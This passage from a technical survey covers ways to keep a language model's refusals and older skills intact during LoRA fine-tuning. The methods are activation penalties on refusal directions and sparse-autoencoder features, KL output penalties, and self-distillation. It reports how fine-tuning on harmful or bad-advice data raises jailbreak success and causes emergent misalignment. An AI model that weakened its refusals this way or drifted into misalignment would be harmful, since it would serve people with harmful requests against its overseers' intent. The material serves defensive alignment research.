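A projection limits which updates training can make. An activation penalty instead adds a loss that grows as the model's activations on chosen inputs move away from those of the reference model. Training can still make any update that has little effect on those activations.

### The procedure

Before training, the team chooses which layers and token positions to hold, and on which inputs. With a LoRA adapter, each training step then has four parts:

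1. Run a batch of the chosen inputs with the adapter off and record the activations h₀.
2. Run the same batch with the adapter on and record the activations h.
3. Add the penalty λ‖φ(h) − φ(h₀)‖², averaged over tokens and summed over layers, to the task loss.
4. Update B and A.

The function φ picks out what to hold. It can return the whole vector, its component along one direction, or a few selected features.

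Part 1 needs no second copy of the model. If the inputs are a fixed set of protected prompts, a team can also run it once and store the result. For 500 prompts of 100 tokens each, storing 4,096 numbers per token at each of seven layers takes about 2.9 GB in 16-bit precision.

The choice of layer also determines which adapter weights the penalty can affect. A penalty at layer 20 sends gradients only to the adapter matrices in layers 1 to 20, so later layers train on the task loss alone.

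### Whole vectors: LDIFS

Each transformer layer reads a running vector for every token, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. The simplest activation penalty keeps this whole vector close to its value in the original model. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea for image models in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, calling it LDIFS, short for ℓ₂ distance in feature space. They concatenated the activations from several depths of the network and penalized the squared distance between the resulting vector and the original model's, using only the new task's images.

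The experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measured how well a linear classifier could recognize other kinds of images from CLIP's features after full fine-tuning. When CLIP was trained on photographs of house numbers, accuracy on the other tasks fell by an average of 8.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.1 with a penalty pulling every weight equally toward its original value, and 0.3 with LDIFS. Accuracy on house numbers was about 97% with all three methods. Preserving only the last layer's features worked much less well.

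In a run on satellite images, LDIFS let the weights move farther than the equal pull on every weight did, but kept the features closer to the original. The features also moved less on other image collections, although the penalty was computed only on satellite images. This result is encouraging for penalties measured on the new task's data, but all the inputs were images. The test also favors LDIFS, because a linear classifier takes as input the same features that LDIFS holds in place.

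*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) applied LDIFS to language models with LoRA adapters, penalizing changes to the residual stream at every fifth layer and every token. The penalty had almost no effect on emergent misalignment, as a later section describes. One plausible reason is that squared distance treats all directions alike. If the new task needs a shift of length 10, and an unwanted shift of length 1 along another direction would weaken refusals, the first adds 100 to the penalty and the second adds 1. Strengthening the penalty would probably block the shift the task needs before it prevented the unwanted one.

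### One refusal direction, or several

The alternative is to hold fixed only the part of the activation that matters for refusals. This part lies along the refusal direction r, which is a layer's average activation at the last token of many harmful prompts minus the same average for harmless prompts, scaled to length 1. Earlier research found that increasing an activation's component along r makes a model refuse, and removing that component makes it comply.

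In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models with rank-8 LoRA and recomputed the refusal direction r throughout training. The direction rotated in all three models, most sharply during the first epoch. Their method, ProCon, penalizes |rᵀh − rᵀh₀| at every layer for every answer token in the training data.

They tried a weak penalty throughout training and a strong penalty that ends after the first few passes. They also added 1,000 safety examples to the 16,659 reasoning and dialogue examples in the training set. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over six tests, four of which use jailbreaks.

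| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Plain LoRA | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Weak penalty, safety examples | 17.0% | 12.5% | 21.2% |
| Strong early penalty, safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the new task stayed within about a point of plain LoRA's in every run. But the early penalty requires longer training, because the model improves little at the task while the penalty is on.

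On Llama-2-7B, safety examples without a penalty gave an ASR of 35.3%, so the penalty clearly contributed to the 17.0% ASR. Du and colleagues did not report this control for the other two models. On Llama-3-8B, where the weak penalty alone barely helped, the safety examples may account for most of the improvement.

Du and colleagues argue that ordinary instructions constrain the refusal direction weakly because they all lie on one side of it. Adding safety examples to the training set also extends the penalty to harmful requests, which serve as protected prompts.

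In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, holding the component along r fixed leaves the activation free to move in the 4,095 directions orthogonal to r. Later layers may begin to use some of these directions to determine whether the model refuses, so its refusals could change even though the component along r is fixed. Conversely, a model can keep a low ASR without preserving its refusal direction, as a later section shows.

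*RefusalGuard* protects several directions because other research suggests that refusal depends on more than one. It uses representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains small edits to the hidden states instead of a change ΔW to the weights. If an edit changes h to h̃, the penalty is ‖P(h̃ − h)‖², where P projects onto the refusal directions. Here h is the state just before the edit, not the reference model's state, so a change that arrives from an earlier layer adds nothing to this layer's penalty.

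The paper also reports training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, once with LoRA and once with ReFT. In both runs, activations on harmful prompts aligned less and less with the original refusal directions as the ASR rose. This is only a correlation. ProCon gives better evidence that the drift contributes to the rise, because penalizing changes in the projection onto those directions lowered the ASR, although the penalty may have restrained other changes too.

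*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) warns against relying on directions computed before training. Updates for an unrelated task may start nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions and then turn toward them during training. In its analysis, the loss of alignment early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. An activation penalty measures movement at every step, but it can still miss damage if the important directions change. A team that switches the penalty off early, as in ProCon, should keep measuring the ASR until training ends.

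### Selected features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) used SAE features to prevent emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. From the more than 60,000 features at layer 20, they picked those whose average activation had changed most. They then tested each candidate by adding it to the original model to see whether misalignment appeared, and by reversing it in the misaligned copy to see whether misalignment faded. Of the features that passed, they kept the 20 that affected behavior most strongly before the text became incoherent.

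The penalty is one-sided. For a feature with activation z that rises with misalignment, it is

max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z₀ is the reference model's activation on the same token. If z₀ is 2, a rise to 5 costs 9 and a fall to 1 costs nothing. For features that fall with misalignment, the signs are reversed.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then trained LoRA adapters on six kinds of bad advice or insecure code, penalizing changes in the same 20 features each time. At one penalty strength, misalignment outside the training domain fell by 93% on average. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model learned the narrow task almost as well as it did without the penalty. Penalizing random features did not help, and choosing features only by how much they had changed helped less, so the causal tests were worth running.

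With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after layer 20, so it did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activations with the reference model's during generation, which means the misaligned signal was already present at layer 20, probably in directions outside the 20 features. A second search found more features that could cause misalignment, and blocking both sets kept it consistently lower.

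To protect refusals with this method during math training, a team would have to run harmful prompts as well as math problems, because a sparse feature is inactive on most text. If a refusal feature is zero on every math problem in both models, a penalty measured on math problems is also zero, however much the feature changes on harmful requests. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could use the new task's data because bad advice activates misalignment features.

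### Function vectors

For general skills, the signal to preserve may be the one that represents which task the model is doing. A language model can infer a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, and a small set of attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) carries much of the information about that task. The sum of these heads' average outputs is called the function vector.

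In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the attention heads that form the function vector by giving a model examples with shuffled answers, which usually makes it fail. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average from correct examples, measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, and chose the ten heads with the largest effect.

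Jiang and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning erases old skills or just stops activating them. Adding the original function vector for HellaSwag, the story-continuation test, to a fine-tuned model raised its HellaSwag score by 7.3 points on average. In another run, subtracting the newly trained task's vector raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. Neither intervention changed any weights, so much of the skill must have remained in the model. They conclude that new functions overshadow old ones instead of overwriting them.

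Their training method adds two loss terms. The first penalizes changes in the ten heads' outputs at the last token of each new-task prompt. The second trains the model to match the predictions that the previous model makes with the task's function vector added at layer 9.

They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on a sequence of classification tasks and measured its average score on general tasks with five worked examples in the prompt. The score fell from 54.4 to 27.7 with plain LoRA but only to 53.2 with the two extra terms. The extra terms also raised accuracy on the new tasks from 83.8% to 85.5%. In one sequence with Mistral-7B, however, they lowered the general-task score by 2.4 points when the prompt contained no examples.

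The main comparison adds both terms together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from holding the heads' activations fixed. The experiments also concern general skills. Applying the method to refusals would first require finding heads that signal "refuse this", and these would probably again have to be measured on harmful prompts.

### Adding a direction during training

Preventive steering also uses a direction in the activations, but it adds that direction instead of penalizing movement along it. Kaczér and colleagues describe the version based on persona vectors, which represent character traits. To find a vector for "evil", one has the model answer the same questions under an evil and a helpful system prompt, keeps the answers that show the intended behavior, and subtracts the average activations. During fine-tuning, the program adds this vector e to the activations at one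 layer:

h̃ = h + αe.

After training, it stops adding the vector.

Suppose fitting the training data requires a component of 2 along e. In ordinary training, the adapter learns to supply it. If steering already supplies 2, the adapter has nothing to add, and the component is 0 when steering stops. If steering supplies 5, the adapter learns to subtract 3, and the finished model has less of the trait than it had before training. The steering strength therefore matters, even though the method does not hold the activation at its old value.

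Preventive steering needs no reference run during training, but it requires knowing in advance which trait the data will encourage. It greatly reduced emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning but prevented a model from learning math by reinforcement learning, as a later section describes. To protect refusals, a team could add −r during training, so that training is less likely to make the adapter itself reduce the refusal component. This idea extrapolates from the persona-vector results and would need to be tested.

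### Coupling activations and weights

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines an SAE penalty with a null-space projection in a method called Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC).

For the activation half, they trained an SAE on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses and 30% from general web text. They selected the 100 features most critical to safety on harmful prompts and recorded the aligned model's activations for them. Each training step runs a batch of harmful prompts through the current model and adds the squared change in these features, weighted by 0.5, to the task loss. The harmful prompts have no target answers, so they affect training only through this penalty.

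For the weight half, they ran harmful prompts through the aligned model and collected the inputs to the down-projection in each protected layer. This matrix writes the feed-forward block's output back to the residual stream. As in the previous section, they computed the projector onto directions along which these inputs have almost no component, then multiplied the down-projection's gradient by this projector at every step. They did this only in intermediate layers.

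CWAC's default experiments used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, with 5,000 harmless examples for each of three tasks: movie-review sentiment, news topics and GSM8K math. The table gives averages over these tasks. Each cell lists the share of answers to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe, then task accuracy.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safest other method | CWAC |
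|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52.45% / 85.04% | 18.88% / 78.12% | 10.81% / 85.12% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.03% / 87.16% | 17.64% / 73.75% | 9.77% / 87.78% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64.45% / 85.75% | 33.70% / 74.28% | 24.22% / 85.61% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 42.23% / 90.74% | 19.69% / 84.03% | 10.05% / 91.59% |

Among the other methods, AsFT was the safest for the first three models, and a method that freezes the layers most important to safety was the safest for Gemma. When half of the sentiment data was harmful, unsafe answers on Llama-2-7B rose to 82.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 45.8% with AsFT and 30.8% with CWAC. But on medical questions, Gemma gave more unsafe answers with CWAC (12.6%) than with fine-tuning that mixes in safety examples (9.5%).

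Peng and colleagues' math scores are hard to reconcile with other work. They report 70.8% on GSM8K for Llama-2-7B-Chat after ordinary fine-tuning, while Du and colleagues got 32.2% from the same model with LoRA, and the score in the GuardSpace experiments was about 24%. Differences in training or scoring might explain the gap, but the gap makes the claim of unchanged accuracy harder to judge.

Peng and colleagues also ran each half of CWAC alone. The table lists the share of unsafe answers, averaged over the same three tasks.

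| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight half | Activation half | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64.8% | 19.3% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

Two entries differ from the paper's published averages, which do not match the task scores beside them. The published averages are 17.82% for the weight half on Llama-2-7B and 19.02% for the activation half on Llama-3-8B.

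Either half alone provides most of the protection, and the weight half works better on every model. Adding the activation half clearly helps on Llama-3 and Gemma, makes little difference on Llama-2 and makes Mistral less safe. On Llama-3, GSM8K accuracy was 71.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, about 62% with either half alone and 72.3% with both. Combining two constraints that each lower accuracy should not normally eliminate the loss, so some of these differences may reflect noise or the choice of training settings.

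Once the preparation is done, training takes only slightly longer. The SAE took 6.5 hours on one graphics card and the projectors took 18 minutes. Each pass over the data then took 44 to 46 minutes instead of 42.

### Does either constraint suffice alone?

Peng and colleagues motivate CWAC with a mathematical argument. Leaving out the nonlinearity, they approximate the change in a layer's output as

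Δy ≈ W₀Δh + ΔWh₀,

where Δh is the change in the layer's input. A weight constraint makes the second term small but leaves the first, and an activation constraint does the reverse. They conclude that neither is enough.

On a fixed input, activations change only if something earlier in the model has changed, and in LoRA or full fine-tuning that can only be the weights. Δh therefore depends on ΔW, contrary to the argument's assumption that they are independent. If every earlier weight is unchanged, Δh is zero. It is also zero on the protected prompts if every trained matrix satisfies ΔWh₀ = 0, as shown in the previous section.

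The case against weight constraints therefore applies only to partial or loose ones. CWAC's constraint is partial because it covers the down-projections of some layers and leaves the attention matrices and the rest of the feed-forward blocks free to change. Those changes alter the inputs to the protected matrices, even on the prompts used to build the projectors. An activation penalty is a reasonable way to limit this, and so is projecting every trained matrix, though the experiments did not test the second option.

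A loose constraint lets small errors accumulate. Suppose each of 32 layers adds an error of 0.01 and enlarges the error it receives by 10%. The final error is about 2, or 200 times what one layer adds.

The optimizer may also have weakened CWAC's projection. The published algorithm projects the gradient, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. If the protected activation is (1, 2), a gradient row of (2, −1) satisfies the constraint because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. AdamW's first step turns that row into a multiple of (1, −1), which changes the output because 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1. To avoid this, the code would have to project the final update instead of the gradient. A LoRA layer of the form BAP avoids the problem with any optimizer because the projector P is part of the layer.

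The case against activation constraints is even weaker on the prompts where the constraints apply. One layer's output feeds into the next layer's input, so keeping the full activations fixed at every layer also keeps the result of ΔWh₀ fixed. Peng and colleagues' remaining objection is that unseen prompts produce other activations h′, on which ΔWh′ can be large. This is equally true of a constraint on the model's outputs, which also covers only the inputs used to measure it.

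CWAC's weight constraint doesn't remove this problem either. The argument requires a small ΔW, but the projection restricts only its direction, so changes on similar prompts can still be large. Likewise, the activation constraint covers 100 features and does not bound Δh as a whole.

For a LoRA adapter, a more direct design would give every adapted layer a projector computed from a core set of protected prompts, and apply an activation penalty on other prompts, such as disguised versions of the same requests. The two constraints would then cover different inputs. A fair test would compare this design with the projector alone, using the same total set of prompts for both and comparing them at equal new-task accuracy.

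## Holding outputs fixed: distillation and KL penalties

Unlike the penalties in the previous sections, an output penalty constrains only the probabilities that the model gives to the next token.

### From Learning without Forgetting to a KL penalty

To preserve an image classifier's old outputs, Li and Hoiem added a second loss to training, the cross-entropy between the old network's recorded probabilities and the current network's. They usually gave it the same weight as the new task's loss. They first softened both sets of probabilities by taking square roots and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, so unlikely labels count for more. Three simpler measures of distance worked almost as well.

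A classifier produces one set of probabilities per image, whereas a language model produces one per token. The modern loss therefore averages over tokens:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · average of KL(π₀ ‖ π_θ).

Here π₀ is the reference model's distribution over the next token, π_θ is the tuned model's, and KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens. Cross-entropy differs from this KL divergence only by a term that does not depend on θ, so both give the same gradients. The gradient with respect to the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, is π_θ − π₀. A new LoRA adapter initially leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so the penalty's gradient starts at zero and becomes nonzero only as the model drifts from the reference.

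An output penalty computes the true KL divergence at every step, so it avoids the errors that EWC's quadratic approximation makes for large changes.

The penalty can interfere with learning if it covers the same tokens as the task loss. At each of these tokens, the combined loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals (label + λπ₀)/(1 + λ), where π₀ is the reference model's distribution and the label puts probability 1 on the correct token. If the reference model gives the correct token in a math solution a probability of 0.3 and λ is 1, the combined loss is lowest when the tuned model gives that token a probability of 0.65. If the penalty is applied only to separate protected prompts, it affects the new task only through the weights that the protected prompts and the new task share.

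### Distance in weights and distance in outputs

Benjamin and colleagues tested how well weight distance reflects output change by training a small image classifier and tracking how far its weights and outputs moved. A weight change of a given size altered the outputs more early in training than later. For most of training, the distances that the weights and outputs moved between one pass over the data and the next were negatively correlated. Their distances from the starting point were more closely related, since both increased together, but the ratio between them kept changing. A weight penalty of fixed strength therefore permits different amounts of behavioral change at different stages of training.

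They also found that a few hundred inputs were enough to estimate the distance between two networks' outputs to within a few percent, so they tried using this distance to prevent forgetting. They trained a network on eight versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, keeping 1,024 old examples with the network's old outputs and penalizing departures from those outputs. The network forgot less than when it retrained on the correct labels of the same examples, and less than with EWC. Synaptic intelligence, a weight penalty that tracks how much each weight has contributed to reducing the loss, did better than the output penalty.

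The comparison is somewhat unfair to EWC, because Benjamin and colleagues tuned the strength of their own penalty but took EWC's from its original paper. Their method needed less memory than EWC, which for a network of this size has to store about as many numbers as 1,465 digit images contain.

### The adapter-off teacher

In full fine-tuning, an output penalty needs a second copy of the model, which takes up about 14 GB for 7 billion parameters in 16-bit precision. With a LoRA adapter, as for an activation penalty, the program can instead run each batch with the adapter off and then on. It then computes the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities.

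The adapter-off forward pass needs no gradients but still takes time. In LoRA training, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, because the frozen matrices need no weight gradients. If the penalty uses the current training batch, the extra pass increases total computation by roughly half. Separate protected prompts need all three passes (forward with the adapter off, forward with it on, and backward), so a team might include only a few in each step.

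The probabilities also use memory. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one distribution for each of 4,096 positions takes up about 2.1 GB in 32-bit precision. A program can reduce this by processing positions in smaller groups. For a fixed set of protected prompts, it can also store the reference model's outputs once, which the next section covers under replay.

If the safety training is in an earlier adapter that isn't merged into the weights, that adapter must stay on while the new one is off.

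### One token in both directions

Suppose the first token of an answer decides whether the model refuses a harmful request. The reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first:

KL(π₀ ‖ π_θ) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats

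KL(π_θ ‖ π₀) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The first line, the forward KL, weights each token by the reference model's probability, so it mainly penalizes the tuned model for no longer producing tokens the reference model often produced. The second line, the reverse KL, weights each token by the tuned model's probability, so it mainly penalizes producing tokens the reference model rarely produced.

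The difference grows when the old model was nearly certain. If the probability of compliance rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the forward KL is 0.10 and the reverse KL is 0.37. If it falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the values swap. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a new kind of answer more heavily, such as compliance with a request the model almost always refused, or refusal of a harmless one it almost always answered. Forward KL is the stronger penalty when the model loses an answer it used to give some of the time.

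Over whole answers, forward KL averages over text written by the reference model, and reverse KL averages over text written by the tuned model. Suppose the tuned model begins to comply with a harmful request. A penalty measured only on the reference model's refusals compares the two models at the first token but does not cover the harmful text that follows. Measuring on the tuned model's own answers covers that text but requires generating new answers during training.

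### Which prompts the penalty covers

A KL penalty measured on the new task's data does little to constrain the answers to harmful requests. Suppose the reference model begins a refusal with probability 0.0001 on a math problem and 0.99 on a harmful request, and fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of refusing by 4.6 on every prompt. On the math problem, the refusal probability falls to about 0.000001 and the forward KL is 0.0004, so a penalty measured on math would be very small. On the harmful request, the refusal probability falls to 0.5 and the forward KL is 0.64, more than 1,700 times as large.

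Li and Hoiem's experiments show the same weakness in real networks. They took a classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects, and taught it a second task. The table shows how many percentage points of ImageNet accuracy the classifier lost under each of three methods. Only joint training reused the ImageNet photographs and labels.

| New task | Fine-tuning | Output penalty on new images | Joint training |
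|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Bird species | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The penalty prevented more than half of the loss with photographs of objects or birds, but little more than a quarter with handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. Joint training lost almost nothing, so the network had room for both tasks. The penalty lacked inputs that exercised the old skill, which protected prompts would supply.

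### Drift on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

KL on new-task data is a poor constraint on refusals, but it may still indicate how much a training run has damaged a model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method and no KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on six tests of older skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the new task was math.

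Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a single quantity that predicted forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was the forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts. In the language models, a quadratic function of this KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

They compared it with other candidates in a much smaller network trained to recognize clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. They fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognized clothes. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained.

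| Quantity | Place | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | Outputs | 96% |
| Reverse KL on the new task | Outputs | 93% |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | Weights | 58% |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | Weights | 58% |
| Squared-distance change in activations | Activations | 55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | Weights | 34% |

Although the Fisher information came from the old task's inputs, as in EWC, it predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence on the new task.

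The small network also made it possible to test whether low drift explains reinforcement learning's advantage. Suppose that for a picture of a 6, the original network gives probabilities of 0.1 to "0", 0.3 to "2", 0.2 to "4" and a total of 0.4 to the odd digits. Training it to label every even digit "0" gives perfect accuracy, but the reverse KL from the original network is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. The closest distribution with perfect accuracy drops the odd digits and keeps the other probabilities in proportion, giving 1/6 to "0", 1/2 to "2" and 1/3 to "4". Its reverse KL is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51.

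Shenfeld and colleagues computed this closest distribution for each image and used labels drawn from it for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network on both tasks. The choice of target answers therefore mattered more than the training algorithm. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the model close to the original because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives, whereas fixed answers from another source may be very different from what the model would write.

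Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but with a weaker link between forgetting and KL. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They measured forgetting as the average drop on tasks they had not trained on, including two safety datasets. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with each cell listing the forward KL on the new task, then the average drop in percentage points.

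| Training answers | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the original model | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Written by a larger model | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |

Reinforcement learning has the lowest KL and the least forgetting on all three tasks. But its KL on arithmetic puzzles, where the model forgot nothing, is higher than the KL of the supervised run that lost 26.2 points. Between the two supervised methods, the one with the higher KL forgot less on two of the three tasks. Across 18 runs with two small models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. The very large KL values for arithmetic explain part of why this correlation is weaker than in *RL's Razor*, but taking the logarithm of KL raises it only to about 0.62.

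A team can therefore use new-task KL to compare runs on the same task, but should not carry a "safe" value over from one task to another. Both studies also measured KL in runs that were not trained to minimize it on the new task's fixed answers. In such runs, drift on math and drift elsewhere may rise together because both reflect how far training has moved the model. A penalty on math alone can reduce drift on math without reducing it much elsewhere. The studies also provide little evidence about refusals, because *RL's Razor* does not test them and Chen and colleagues average their safety scores with the rest.

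Neither paper reports a LoRA run. In *RL's Razor*, the weight changes had full rank under every training method, which a LoRA update cannot have. Low rank limits which output changes are possible, so the relation between KL and forgetting could differ for an adapter. A team could check this by plotting forgetting against KL for the checkpoints it already saves for the trade-off curve.

### Learning from the model's own answers

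On-policy training uses answers that the current model has just written. Chen and colleagues tested whether this or the KL penalty that reinforcement learning usually includes protected the models in their experiments. Removing the penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data and trained on the correct ones. Using only the original model's answers was not enough, as the first row of the table shows, because they become outdated once the model has changed.

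The KL penalty had little effect here because on-policy training already keeps drift low. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on a customer's fixed answers doesn't limit drift in this way, so a KL penalty could still be useful there.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but customers usually supply examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses one model in two roles:

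1. The student sees only the customer's prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher is the same model with an expert's answer added to its prompt. It computes next-token probabilities at each position of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights then move a small step toward the student's.

The teacher must do the task well and stay close to the original model. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems on its own and all of them with the expert's answer in its prompt. The KL divergence between the prompted model, which serves as the teacher, and the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the expert answers.

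Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model separately on three tasks. Each cell lists accuracy on the new task, then the average score on six tests of older skills.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.1% / 65.5% | 42.9% / 65.5% | 30.1% / 65.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2% / 53.4% | 63.2% / 56.0% | 35.5% / 60.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then repair | 66.0% / 60.2% | 63.1% / 63.7% | 35.6% / 62.6% |
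| SDFT | 70.2% / 64.5% | 70.6% / 65.4% | 40.2% / 65.4% |

SDFT learned more and forgot less than supervised fine-tuning on all three tasks, so weaker training cannot explain its advantage. After training on chemistry, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 47.9% to 46.5% with SDFT and to 36.8% with supervised fine-tuning. SDFT's instruction-following score fell more than its average score did, from 74.3% to 66.8%, but supervised fine-tuning cut it to 35.3%. None of the six tests measures refusals.

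In the tool-use task, training on fixed answers from the same teacher worked less well than SDFT, so training on the student's own answers seems to matter. Generating them makes training about four times slower. The method also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it was four points ahead with 7 billion parameters and seven with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty using it to turn an ordinary chat model into one that reasons step by step. Staying close to the old outputs is a disadvantage when the task calls for very different ones. KL penalties have the same problem, which is discussed in the later section on direct comparisons.

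All these runs updated every weight. With LoRA, the slowly moving teacher would need only a second copy of the adapter. The simplest teacher would be the model with its adapter off and the expert's answer in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues tried the equivalent in full fine-tuning, where the teacher's weights were frozen. Training was stable but less effective, because the teacher didn't benefit from what the student had learned. Using the student's current weights as the teacher made training unstable.

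If the student begins to refuse less, the moving teacher gradually does too, and the loss has no term comparing either model with the reference model. A KL penalty toward the adapter-off model on protected prompts would add such a term, but the experiments did not include one.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, describe other methods from 2026 that instead give the teacher error messages from the student's failed attempt, a verified solution, or lessons drawn from earlier solutions. They also cite work in which self-distillation did worse than reinforcement learning.

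Uemura and Suzuki offer a theory of why self-distillation forgets less. They model reasoning as a path through a graph in which most steps are routine and a few are difficult. The teacher receives hints only about the difficult steps, so its probabilities differ from the student's only there, and training changes only those steps. Supervised fine-tuning on a complete path changes every step, including routine ones that earlier tasks also use. The proof assumes a model with separate parameters for each step. In a LoRA adapter, every step passes through the same B and A, so a correction at one difficult step can still change the others.

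### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Distillation can also restore behavior that ordinary fine-tuning has damaged. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a company assistant that loses some of its ability to follow instructions when it learns from internal documents. In the repair stage, the tuned model writes answers, and a teacher scores each token by the reverse KL. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), this teacher is the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, and the developers of GLM-5 use the same approach to preserve skills between stages of reinforcement learning.

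After supervised fine-tuning, Shenfeld and colleagues distilled from the original model on general-purpose prompts (the repair row in the previous table). This recovered between 45% and 81% of the lost skill, depending on the task, and changed accuracy on the new task by no more than 0.2 points. SDFT still scored higher on both prior skills and the new task.

Repair is attractive for someone who has already trained a LoRA adapter, because the teacher is the same model with the adapter off. Thinking Machines also provides some evidence that adapters suit on-policy distillation, though its experiment measured learning rather than forgetting. In that experiment, on math with a stronger model as the teacher, a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after supervised training and by 6% after on-policy distillation.

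To repair refusals, the prompts would have to include harmful requests, since general-purpose prompts rarely trigger a refusal. The form of the loss may matter too. Thinking Machines scores only the token that the student sampled. If fine-tuning has left the student refusing only once in 1,000 attempts, it will almost never sample a refusal for the loss to reinforce, although the loss can still make the compliant tokens less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, which made their training more stable. With that version, the higher probability that the teacher gives to refusing affects the loss from the first token, even when the student's answer begins with "Sure".

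## Replaying old examples

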